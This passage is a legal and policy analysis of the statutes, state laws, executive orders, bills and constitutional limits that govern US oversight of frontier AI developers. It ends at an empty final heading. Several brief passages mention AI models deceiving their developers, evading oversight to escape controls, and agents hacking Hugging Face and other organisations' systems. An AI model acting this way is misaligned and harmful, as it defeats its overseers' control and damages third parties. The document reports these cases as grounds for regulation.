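Congress has passed no general law that makes AI developers tell the federal government what they are training. Presidents who wanted that information, or wanted to restrict AI, have had to use older statutes written for other purposes. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Export Control Reform Act both depend on some foreign connection, which is largely why compute rules treat foreign and domestic users differently. Only the Defense Production Act gives the government a general power to demand information from a purely American company.

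### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared a national emergency block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The emergency must involve a threat "which has its source in whole or substantial part outside the United States". If a foreign intelligence service tried to steal an American developer's model weights, the president could freeze the assets of the people involved. The act would be of little use if the developer's own model deceived its staff, because that threat would come from inside the United States.

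President Trump's January 2021 order on cloud customers relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, so the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal covered only foreign customers. The department would have needed another statute to require cloud providers to identify American customers too.

In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not let a president impose tariffs. The majority reasoned that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to tax them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026), the majority described the act's other powers as ways of sanctioning foreigners or "controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce".

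A president can still use the act to bar American providers from serving a particular Chinese company. The Court's remark about domestic actors offers only limited support for regulating OpenAI or Anthropic, even though both sell their models abroad. The justices were describing how earlier presidents had used the act, and a president would still have to identify a foreign threat.

Three of the six justices in the majority also applied the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to take a step of great economic or political importance. The other three thought the ordinary meaning of the statute's words was enough to decide the case. If a president used an older statute to create a licensing system for AI models, opponents would probably raise both arguments.

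### The Export Control Reform Act

BIS draws its export powers from this 2018 act, which does not cover a model that an American company trains and uses at home.

The controls on "U.S. persons" come closest to regulating Americans' conduct directly. BIS defines the prohibited "support" very broadly. According to *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, it includes any contract, service or employment that a person knows may assist a prohibited project. An American engineer could break the rule by advising a Chinese chip factory without leaving the United States, but could train a dangerous model for an American employer without breaking it, unless the work helped one of the listed projects, such as a missile programme.

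Even when the Commerce Department used export law against Anthropic's models in June 2026, it had to frame the restriction around access by foreign persons.

### Section 705 of the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the president could direct industry towards military needs. Section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when it is needed to administer the act. This power extends to companies with no foreign customers, owners or staff, and anyone who wilfully refuses to answer commits a crime.

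The Commerce Department, which exercises this power for the president, has mostly used it to survey industries that matter to defence. It surveyed the supply chains for information and communications technology in 2022, and last surveyed the AI industry in 1994. These were one-time surveys that did not require companies to keep reporting.

President Biden used the act for something more ambitious. Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, told the department to collect continuing reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, powerful general-purpose models. The provisional threshold was 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training compute, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to report on:

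- how they were training the models and protecting the training from interference;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they were secured;
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously.

This remains the only time the federal government has required developers to report regularly on their frontier models. The requirement applied from the start of training, so it also covered models that companies never released. The department had begun demanding reports by late January 2024 but published little about them. That September, BIS proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. It had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

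### Was the reporting duty lawful?

Republicans had attacked the duty from the start. At a House hearing in March 2024, Nancy Mace, who chaired the subcommittee, called the use of the act "executive overreach and quite frankly illegal", as The Washington Times (2024) reported. She objected that the new powers had no obvious end date, and doubted that the Commerce Department could protect developers' secrets, since hackers had broken into its employees' email the year before. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation, said the order would let the government watch a whole industry for risks unrelated to production. Gerry Connolly, a Democrat, defended Biden, saying Congress was doing nothing about an urgent subject.

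The memorandum on existing authorities, written in 2024, calls the main legal objections "legally dubious". Congress has repeatedly widened the act's definition of national defence, and section 705 is a power to gather information, so it matters little that the duty did not increase production. The memorandum concedes that the order was unusual for peacetime. When Congress renewed the act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush said that using section 705 even for ordinary industrial surveys in peacetime would intrude on American business owners and workers.

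Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, read the act more narrowly. They describe the part containing section 705 as a collection of provisions for administering the statute and doubt that it could support compulsory vetting of AI models. They accept that officials may inspect a company's books, records and property, but think the purpose should be to find weak points in the country's preparations for war and similar emergencies.

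Ball and Frazier were writing about a government that wanted to test models itself, while the memorandum defended a reporting requirement. Much of the information Biden demanded, such as who is training large models and how well they guard the weights, resembles what an industrial survey would collect. Safety-test results fit that description less well, and an order to hand over a model would be harder still to justify. No court ruled on these questions before Trump revoked the order, so a future president who revived the requirement would face the same legal uncertainty.

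### Other powers in the act, and whether it is still in force

The Defense Production Act also lets the president require companies to prioritize certain government contracts and, on paper, gives the president power to allocate materials and services. The memorandum suggests that a president could in theory give scarce chips only to developers that met safety requirements, or order the others to work on something else. No president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, and the memorandum describes such a use as unlikely.

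Section 708 may be more useful to developers that want to slow down together. It lets companies make voluntary agreements that the president approves, and gives them a defence against antitrust suits for carrying them out. The memorandum mentions agreements to pause training runs or limit how quickly they grow. Amodei and OpenAI's leaders have called for this kind of coordination, and Section 708 would let a willing president protect it without a new statute.

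The Defense Production Act was still in force in early December 2026, but most of it was due to expire on 11 December unless Congress renewed it again. The latest extension, a single clause in a stopgap spending law reprinted in the Congressional Record (2026), moved the expiry date from 30 September. The Senate passed that law by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, and the president signed it in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

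Section 705 would expire with most of the Defense Production Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists a few provisions that Congress exempted from the expiry date, and section 705 is not among them. Section 708 is exempt, so its antitrust defence would survive a lapse.

There is a real possibility that the Defense Production Act will lapse. It lapsed in October and November 2025, and for most of a year from October 1990, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Government funding also runs out on 11 December 2026, and Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported that another stopgap was the most likely outcome. The White House had reportedly suggested funding the government until 31 March. Continued funding does not renew the act automatically, so the next stopgap would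 have to include another clause extending it.

A House committee voted 41 to 0 in April for a bill that would extend the Defense Production Act to September 2031, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would also limit the power to prioritise contracts to declared emergencies and disasters, making it harder to use that power to control AI developers at other times. No senator had introduced a matching bill by mid-August.

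The Trump administration has used the act to increase production of energy and minerals. It has not publicly used section 705 to replace the reports that Biden required.

### What developers must now report

Since the 2023 duty ended, states have passed binding laws, while the White House has asked for voluntary cooperation. The table compares these measures with the bills now before Congress.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Whom it covers | What officials would learn |
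|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 federal reporting duty | Revoked January 2025 | Developers training above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Training activities, security of weights, test results |
| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Developers training above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with more duties for the largest | Serious incidents; summaries of risks from internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Large developers training above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Serious incidents |
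| June 2026 executive order | Voluntary | Developers that take part | What a new model can do, shortly before release |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Six companies | Unclear until the audit arrangements are public |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Frontier developers | Results of evaluations |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Frontier developers | Evidence needed to approve a release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Frontier developers | What evaluators see inside the companies |

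### California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Counting these later stages partly addresses a weakness of thresholds based on pre-training, which miss much of what makes recent models capable. The most extensive duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

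These large developers must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It applies regardless of a developer's nationality, so a Chinese company that did business in California and met both thresholds would have the same duties as Anthropic.

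SB 53 is unusual because it covers internal use. Large developers must explain how they manage the risk that a model they use internally will evade their oversight, and must regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of their risk assessments. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

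The definition of a critical incident is narrow, however, and mostly requires death, bodily injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. A model that deceives its own developer to escape controls also counts, but only outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents physically hurt nobody when they hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so the company probably did not have to report the attack under this law.

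The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in less than an hour. Publicity and lawsuits probably give a large developer more reason to comply than the penalty does.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025, after agreeing to changes that brought it close to California's law. Like that law, it covers developers that use more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and have revenue above $500 million. They must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

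Neither law allows the state to stop a company from training or releasing a model. Officials also depend largely on what the developer chooses to write in its plan and summaries, because neither law provides for government evaluators inside the company.

### The fight over overriding state laws

Opponents of state regulation have tried to persuade Congress to override it. In May 2025 the House approved a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Late in the year, supporters tried and failed to add similar language to the annual defence bill.

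President Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the order's effect depends on the courts, Congress and how much states want the money.

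SB 53 and the RAISE Act have similar requirements, and their heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Supporters of a single national rule argue that developers cannot follow fifty different ones, which is reasonable in general but a weak argument against these two laws. The complaint that state rules crush start-ups also applies better to other state laws. Overriding SB 53 and the RAISE Act without a federal replacement would leave no law that requires developers to report on catastrophic risk.

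### The June 2026 order and the White House Accord

In May 2026, while the Trump administration was considering a review system for frontier models, Ball and Frazier proposed a voluntary one. Developers would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a model two or three weeks before release. If the center found a serious cyber danger, the government's cybersecurity agency could help hospitals, states and companies prepare. Developers would have a reason to agree, because none would want to be blamed for an attack that a test could have predicted.

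Trump's executive order of 2 June resembled this plan. It called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release (Lawfare, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*). The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

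Despite the disclaimer, it is still unclear how voluntary the system is. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. It got approval for a general release about 12 days later. OpenAI had no published legal duty to wait, but the Commerce Department had used export controls against Anthropic two weeks earlier. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that this made the request hard to refuse.

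The Center for American Progress is a liberal think tank and a critic of Trump, so its account of motives needs some caution, though it accepts that another administration might have acted similarly over Anthropic's Mythos model. Its strongest point is that outsiders cannot check whether officials treat competing developers alike, because the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and did not publish it. The think tank gives the example of a president who approves a model from a company in which his family has invested and holds back a competitor's.

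Based on public information, the system also applies only when a developer plans to release a model. A developer that keeps its best model for its own research may have nothing to submit, although the unpublished framework could have broader terms.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026, deals more directly with what happens inside developers. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Reuters (2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check.

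The commitments are voluntary, and a company that breaks them faces no specific penalty. Their value will depend on whether the auditors can examine models in internal use and whether they must report their findings to the government. If only the company's managers see an audit, it might improve the company's safety work, but officials would learn nothing from it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might be able to act against a company that publicly misrepresents its safety work, because it can punish deceptive business practices. The memorandum on existing authorities lists the FTC's consumer protection powers among the more promising options. The commission confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. A subpoena is binding, unlike the Accord, but it is issued for an investigation of particular companies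 and does not create a continuing duty to report.

### Three bills in Congress

In December 2024, five senators, two of them Republicans, introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. It would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations before their developers deployed them. The bill defined deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so a model that never left the company would not have needed review. The bill expired when that Congress ended two weeks later.

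By 4 December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three stronger proposals, which the newsletter Transformer (2026) compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they would control developers:

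- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, in its revised form, would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

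The SAFE AI Act best addresses the risk that a misaligned model will do damage before release, because evaluators inside a company could see how the company uses its models. Approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, is better suited to preventing misuse by customers. Liability helps mainly when the developer can pay for the harm and a court can trace it to the model.

Timing is a problem for all three. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 must be reintroduced in the next one. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, so if Congress passed it in June 2027, they would begin in December 2028. Anthropic, whose models the Act would cover, expects transformative AI by 2028.

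### Why rules for domestic developers have been harder to pass

Controls on China have a political advantage, because the companies that lose access have few defenders in Congress. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act, aimed at foreign users, in January 2026. Opponents of regulating American developers argue that it will help China win. At the 2024 hearing, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said it would have been a "Sputnik moment" if a Chinese company had launched a product like ChatGPT first. Even the senators who proposed a review office that year put American dominance in their bill's title and said the industry must keep its advantage over foreign adversaries.

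Developers and investors also spend heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. It favours one national framework over separate state rules, and its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. The industry funds both sides, but more of the known money goes to opponents of state regulation. Donations alone cannot explain the 99 to 1 Senate vote, which went against what many of the largest companies wanted.

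Views on oversight do not consistently follow party lines either. Republicans led the opposition to Biden's reporting requirement, but a Republican president later gained far more influence over the release of new models. The Center for American Progress considers Biden's rules for AI and cloud companies small compared with that influence. It wants Congress to give presidents a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, subject to disclosure and court review. Trahan and Schiff are Democrats, while the SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer. Many Republican state officials opposed the ban on state AI laws because it would have taken power from their legislatures.

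Voters appear to be less divided than politicians. In *Reward, Risk, and Regulation*, a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80 per cent of American adults, including large majorities of both parties, wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. But the question was about rules in general and did not mention a licence or a specific cost. People can also support safety rules without choosing a candidate because of them.

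Data centres, which bring noise, construction and competition for electricity to particular towns, are a more immediate target of public anger. The Center for American Progress sees this anger as a sign of growing distrust of AI, and warns that rules for frontier models alone will not resolve it. Blocking data centres does not provide oversight of frontier models either. Refusing permission for one may satisfy a county's residents, but it gives the county no information about the models the company is already running elsewhere.

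## Constitutional limits on monitoring domestic developers

A developer that objects to a monitoring law can ask a court to block it, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has already sued over two state AI laws. Companies can rely on the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, and on the First, which protects speech and the right not to speak. The Constitution also protects property, including trade secrets, and limits what a president can do without Congress. These provisions restrict governments, so a company that chooses to check its customers or admit auditors raises no constitutional question.

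The table compares three measures, from mildest to strictest. No court has ruled on any of them as applied to frontier developers, so the outcomes are predictions based on rulings about subjects such as banks, hotels, pesticides and encryption software.

| Measure | Aimed at American companies | Aimed at foreigners abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Compute providers must identify large customers | Probably lawful | Almost certainly lawful |
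| Developers must report training runs and safety results | Probably lawful for figures; contested for judgements about risk | Few constitutional obstacles, but hard to enforce |
| Developers need a licence before training or release | Contested if Congress passes a law; doubtful if a president acts alone | Few constitutional obstacles, but hard to enforce |

### Customer records held by a provider

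The nearest precedent for provider checks is *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), in which the Supreme Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act's record-keeping and reporting rules by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that requiring banks to keep records was not a search, because officials could see the records only through a subpoena or similar legal process. It also held that banks could not object to reporting large cash transactions, because the banks were parties to those transactions. But two justices in the majority warned that a significant extension of the reporting rules would raise difficult constitutional questions.

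The Court did not decide whether customers could object to the reports, because none of the depositors who sued had shown that they made a transaction that had to be reported. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), federal agents investigating an untaxed whiskey business had subpoenaed a suspect's cheques and deposit slips from his banks. The Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect him, because the records belonged to the banks and he had given them the information voluntarily. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* points out that a broad version of the doctrine would leave a vast amount of digital information unprotected, because people share so much with technology companies by using their products.

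The Court has since narrowed the doctrine, though *Miller* is still good law. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that police conduct a search when they obtain a week of someone's phone location records. In June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, it extended this to about two hours of location records held by Google. According to WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026), the majority compared those records to emails, documents and photographs, which people reasonably regard as their own even when they are on Google's servers.

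When an AI developer rents chips, the training data, code and model weights it leaves with its provider resemble the documents mentioned in *Chatrie*, so officials would probably need a warrant to see them. The developer's name, payments and chip-hours are closer to the deposit slips in *Miller*. Lu, writing before *Chatrie*, made a similar distinction, because providers already use billing and usage figures to run their businesses.

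*Chatrie* gives customers a new argument, though a weak one for a company renting 20,000 chips. Justice Alito warned in his dissent that the majority's reasoning could extend to a person's Amazon purchases. A developer might say that a log of its training runs reveals its plans, just as a log of a phone's movements reveals a person's life. But *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* concerned individuals who can hardly avoid carrying a phone, and the Court has long given businesses less privacy protection than individuals.

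Lower courts have also accepted much wider demands. Pacific Legal Foundation (2025), a libertarian law firm, objected in a Supreme Court brief to a ruling that let the IRS collect three years of records on more than 14,000 customers of a cryptocurrency exchange. The court relied on the third-party doctrine, although the customer who sued had a contract saying the records were his. A compute threshold near the frontier would affect far fewer people.

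Customers may also struggle to get their objections heard. The government sends its demand to the provider, which cannot assert its customers' Fourth Amendment rights, as Just Security's *Resolving Carpenter's Third Party Paradox* explains. A customer who never learns of the demand cannot challenge it.

The Fourth Amendment restricts private companies only when they act as agents of the government, and a law requiring compute providers to search their customers' files could make them agents. Lu compares compute providers to internet companies that find images of child abuse. Federal law requires those companies to report the images but not to look for them, and several appeals courts have therefore treated their searches as private. Mandatory searches of customers' models would be much harder to treat as private, because providers do not appear to examine models for their own purposes.

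If a provider's software flags a job as a possible training run and no employee looks at it, officials could probably receive the alert. Some appeals courts would require a warrant before officials opened the customer's files, because opening them would reveal more than the provider knew. Other appeals courts have allowed officials to open flagged files without a warrant if the software is reliable enough.

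A law that made providers unlock encrypted data would also face a First Amendment challenge. Lu argues that writing the necessary code would be compelled speech. The question arose in 2016, when the FBI wanted Apple to write software to bypass the security of a gunman's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the courts settled it. A rule limited to the customer's identity and total compute use avoids these problems, so it would probably survive a constitutional challenge.

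### Reports and inspections inside the company

When a developer runs its own data centre, officials have no cloud provider to ask for information and must ask the developer itself. Federal agencies have broad power to demand reports from corporations. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court let the Federal Trade Commission require salt producers to show that they were obeying an order. An agency's demand is generally acceptable if it is within the agency's authority, reasonably specific and relevant to its inquiry. Corporations cannot refuse to answer by claiming the privilege against self-incrimination, which belongs only to individuals.

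Entering a developer's premises is more difficult. Los Angeles required hotels to keep guest records and show them to police on demand, and a hotelier who refused could be jailed for up to six months. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule by five votes to four because hotels had no chance to object to a neutral decision-maker before being punished. The city could still require hotels to keep the records, and police could demand them with an administrative subpoena, which an officer can issue without a judge, as long as the hotel could contest it first.

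The Court makes an exception for "closely regulated" industries, whose owners know that inspectors may arrive without a warrant. It listed only four in *Patel*: selling alcohol, dealing in guns, mining and running a vehicle scrapyard. Hotels did not qualify, partly because nothing about running one creates a clear and significant risk to the public.

Supporters of the SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies, could argue that frontier AI belongs on the list because of that risk, citing the incidents in which models broke into other organisations' systems. Developers would reply that the Court has also looked for a history of close government supervision, and that AI companies have had almost none. The developers' argument is stronger for now because the list is so short.

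Congress could avoid the dispute by letting a company contest each demand before a judge. It could also use the kind of warrant that the Supreme Court approved for workplace safety inspectors in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978). The inspectors did not need evidence that a particular business had broken the law, so long as they chose it under a neutral plan. Such a system would probably satisfy the Fourth Amendment, though it would cause some delay. But an evaluator who reads internal messages all year sees much more than an annual inspector does, and a court might want to limit that access.

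### When a report counts as compelled speech

A requirement to write a report also raises First Amendment questions. In *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (2026), Sokhansanj and Arnold describe three tests that courts use for laws that compel companies to publish information:

- Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws pass.
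- Under intermediate scrutiny, which applies to commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- The most lenient test applies to facts about a company's products or services. The disclosure must be purely factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest, and not unduly burdensome.

The lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still have to pay costs. The Supreme Court held that the state could require him to disclose this. Courts have since applied the test to cigarette warnings and country-of-origin labels on meat.

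In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court made it harder for a disclosure requirement to qualify for the lenient test. California had required pregnancy centres that opposed abortion to tell women that the state offered abortions. The majority held that the lenient test did not apply because abortion was a controversial subject.

Lower courts have taken that reasoning further. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, blocked a California law requiring social media companies to report how they handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The court applied strict scrutiny because the law made companies address controversial political topics, though it suggested that a state could require them to publish their existing policies. In another case it blocked a law that made online businesses assess the risks their products posed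 to children. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that courts have struck down cancer warnings because scientists disagreed about the risk.

These rulings suggest that courts are more likely to uphold a requirement to report facts than one to report judgements on disputed subjects. The number of operations in a training run is a fact, and so is a model's score on a named test. A forecast of whether the model could cause a catastrophe is a judgement. California's SB 53 requires both, but it also lets developers describe the risks in their own words. Making a company publish its own safety plan resembles making it publish an existing moderation policy, which the Ninth Circuit seemed willing to allow. Making it assess catastrophic risk is closer to the children's safety law that the court blocked.

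### xAI's lawsuits

xAI sued California on 29 December 2025 over a different law, AB 2013, which requires companies offering generative AI in the state to publish summaries of their training data. They must describe such things as its sources, its approximate size and whether it includes copyrighted material. The company said that the law compelled it to speak and destroyed its trade secrets. It called the law a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*.

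Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law on 4 March 2026. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, he thought the disclosures were probably commercial speech because they would help people choose between AI models. However, he chose the intermediate test over the lenient one and said there was "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on the First Amendment. It was too early to tell whether the law required more than necessary.

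xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. California repeated the commercial-speech argument in July, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), and the appeal does not appear to have produced a ruling yet. The free-speech lawyers at Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute sided with disclosure. In Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), they argued that transparency laws can break big companies' monopolies on information about their own systems. Some legal experts fear that a broad ruling for the company could undo other transparency laws, as Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reported.

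xAI also sued over Colorado's AI Act on 9 April 2026, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *xAI Takes AI Transparency Fight to 9th Circuit*. That law mainly concerns discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions, such as hiring, so it is less related to frontier safety than SB 53.

Judge Bernal's reasoning would be less useful to a government that wanted developers to report on their internal use of models. He reasoned that the disclosures help customers compare products. A model that never leaves the company is not for sale, so a report on it may not be commercial speech. A court could then apply strict scrutiny to the reporting requirement for these models, which worry many safety researchers.

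The government's best answer would be that such a report is part of regulating a dangerous activity and has little to do with public debate. Airlines, drug makers and nuclear plants must all report safety problems, and companies rarely challenge these duties as compelled speech. Sending the report to a regulator instead of publishing it would help, since the company would not have to speak to the public, but it would not remove every objection. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities confidentially name their major donors to the attorney general. California had rarely used the lists to begin investigations and had accidentally put many of them online.

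Donors have a right to associate privately, which has no obvious equivalent for training runs, so the comparison is limited. The case still suggests that regulators should ask only for information they will use, and keep it secure. Confidential reports of training compute, test results and serious incidents would probably be lawful. A duty to publish forecasts of catastrophe is contested. The Ninth Circuit's ruling in xAI's case may affect whether either requirement would survive a legal challenge.

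### Trade secrets as property

Developers guard their training methods closely, and the Supreme Court treats trade secrets as property. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerned data that a pesticide maker gave the Environmental Protection Agency to get its products approved. For part of the 1970s, federal law guaranteed that the agency would keep such data confidential. The Court held that disclosing data submitted under that guarantee could be a "taking", for which the Fifth Amendment requires compensation. Companies that submitted data later, knowing that the agency might disclose it, had no such claim.

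A reporting law could therefore reduce the government's exposure by stating from the start what officials may publish. Even if a court found a taking, the usual remedy would be money, and the law could remain in force. Developers could respond by citing *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Court said that selling produce was not a special benefit that the government could grant in exchange for property. The Court distinguished the raisins in that case from pesticides, which are dangerous, so the result for AI might depend on whether a court thought it was more like raisins or pesticides.

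The legal risk is greatest when a law makes developers' information public. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand. xAI made a similar trade-secret claim about its training data, but it did not identify its secrets precisely enough. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that Judge Bernal accepted that a dataset could in principle be a trade secret. A developer that described a particular method and showed that a report would reveal it would have a much better case. If the report went only to officials who were legally barred from sharing it, the method would remain secret and the claim would be weak.

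### Are models speech?

A licensing rule, unlike a reporting rule, lets the government block a model's release. Developers would argue that such a rule is a "prior restraint", a requirement to get permission before speaking, which American courts treat with great suspicion. That argument depends on whether a model counts as speech.

The best precedents for developers come from the encryption disputes of the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government required an export licence. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held that the program's source code, the version that programmers write and read, was speech. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government then relaxed its rules, and the case ended without a new ruling on the question. In 2000, another appeals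 court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but said judges should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's interest in restricting it.

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) expect the First Amendment to protect the algorithms that researchers write and discuss, but think it probably does not protect model weights, which they compare to the machine-readable version of a program. Weights are much less like something one person writes for another to read than algorithms are. Defenders of open-weight models can reply that researchers also study, modify and share weights, and that publishing them is the only way to share the complete result of the work.

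A second argument is that the First Amendment protects what models produce. TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* contends that the public has a right to receive information whether or not a person wrote it. The Supreme Court protected readers in this way in 1965, when it held that Americans could receive communist propaganda from abroad without having to ask the post office for it. The law professor Peter Salib argues the opposite in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), reasoning that an output is not the developer's speech because the developer neither chooses nor knows what the model will output. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, to treat a chatbot's words as protected speech.

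Both arguments came up in the debate over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* called the First Amendment criticism of the bill "quite weak".

### A licence before training or release

Under the First Amendment, training is easier to license than release, because running chips looks more like building a reactor than publishing a book. A developer could cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court said that creating information is speech. But a compute limit that applies regardless of the model's output does not target ideas, so a court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny at most.

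Release is harder, particularly if the developer wants to publish the weights. Mark and Scher still think courts would probably permit a licence as an administrative restraint, even if models were speech. The leading case is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas showed them. The Supreme Court required a quick decision, prompt review by a judge, and proof from the censor that the film could be banned.

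Those safeguards are hard to reconcile with safety testing. A regulator may want months to test whether a model will deceive its users, but a court might accept only weeks. A licensing law would need a firm deadline. It would also need published criteria, because the Supreme Court has rejected licences for expression that depend on an official's unlimited discretion. A developer challenging such a law could cite as evidence Judge Lin's ruling that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic.

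The government would rely on *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny, and gave substantial weight to the government's national security judgement. But it stressed that its ruling was narrow, and it relied on a foreign adversary's ability to collect data on 170 million Americans through a company the adversary controlled. A domestic developer is not under foreign control, so the government would have to persuade judges to defer to its predictions about the model itself.

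A ban on publishing AI research would be more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge than either licence. Mark and Scher call it a classic prior restraint, which the government can justify only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable danger. In 1979 a judge stopped a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after others published similar information. Proving comparable danger from a paper on training methods would be difficult.

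Whether Congress could constitutionally require a licence is contested, but a requirement for training a model would be more likely to survive a court challenge than one for releasing it. The requirement would be easiest to defend if it covered only the largest models, set testable standards and gave refused applicants a quick hearing. Refusing to let a company use a model it had already spent a billion dollars training would also raise due process questions, so the law should state that finishing the training gives no right to release.

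### What a president can do alone

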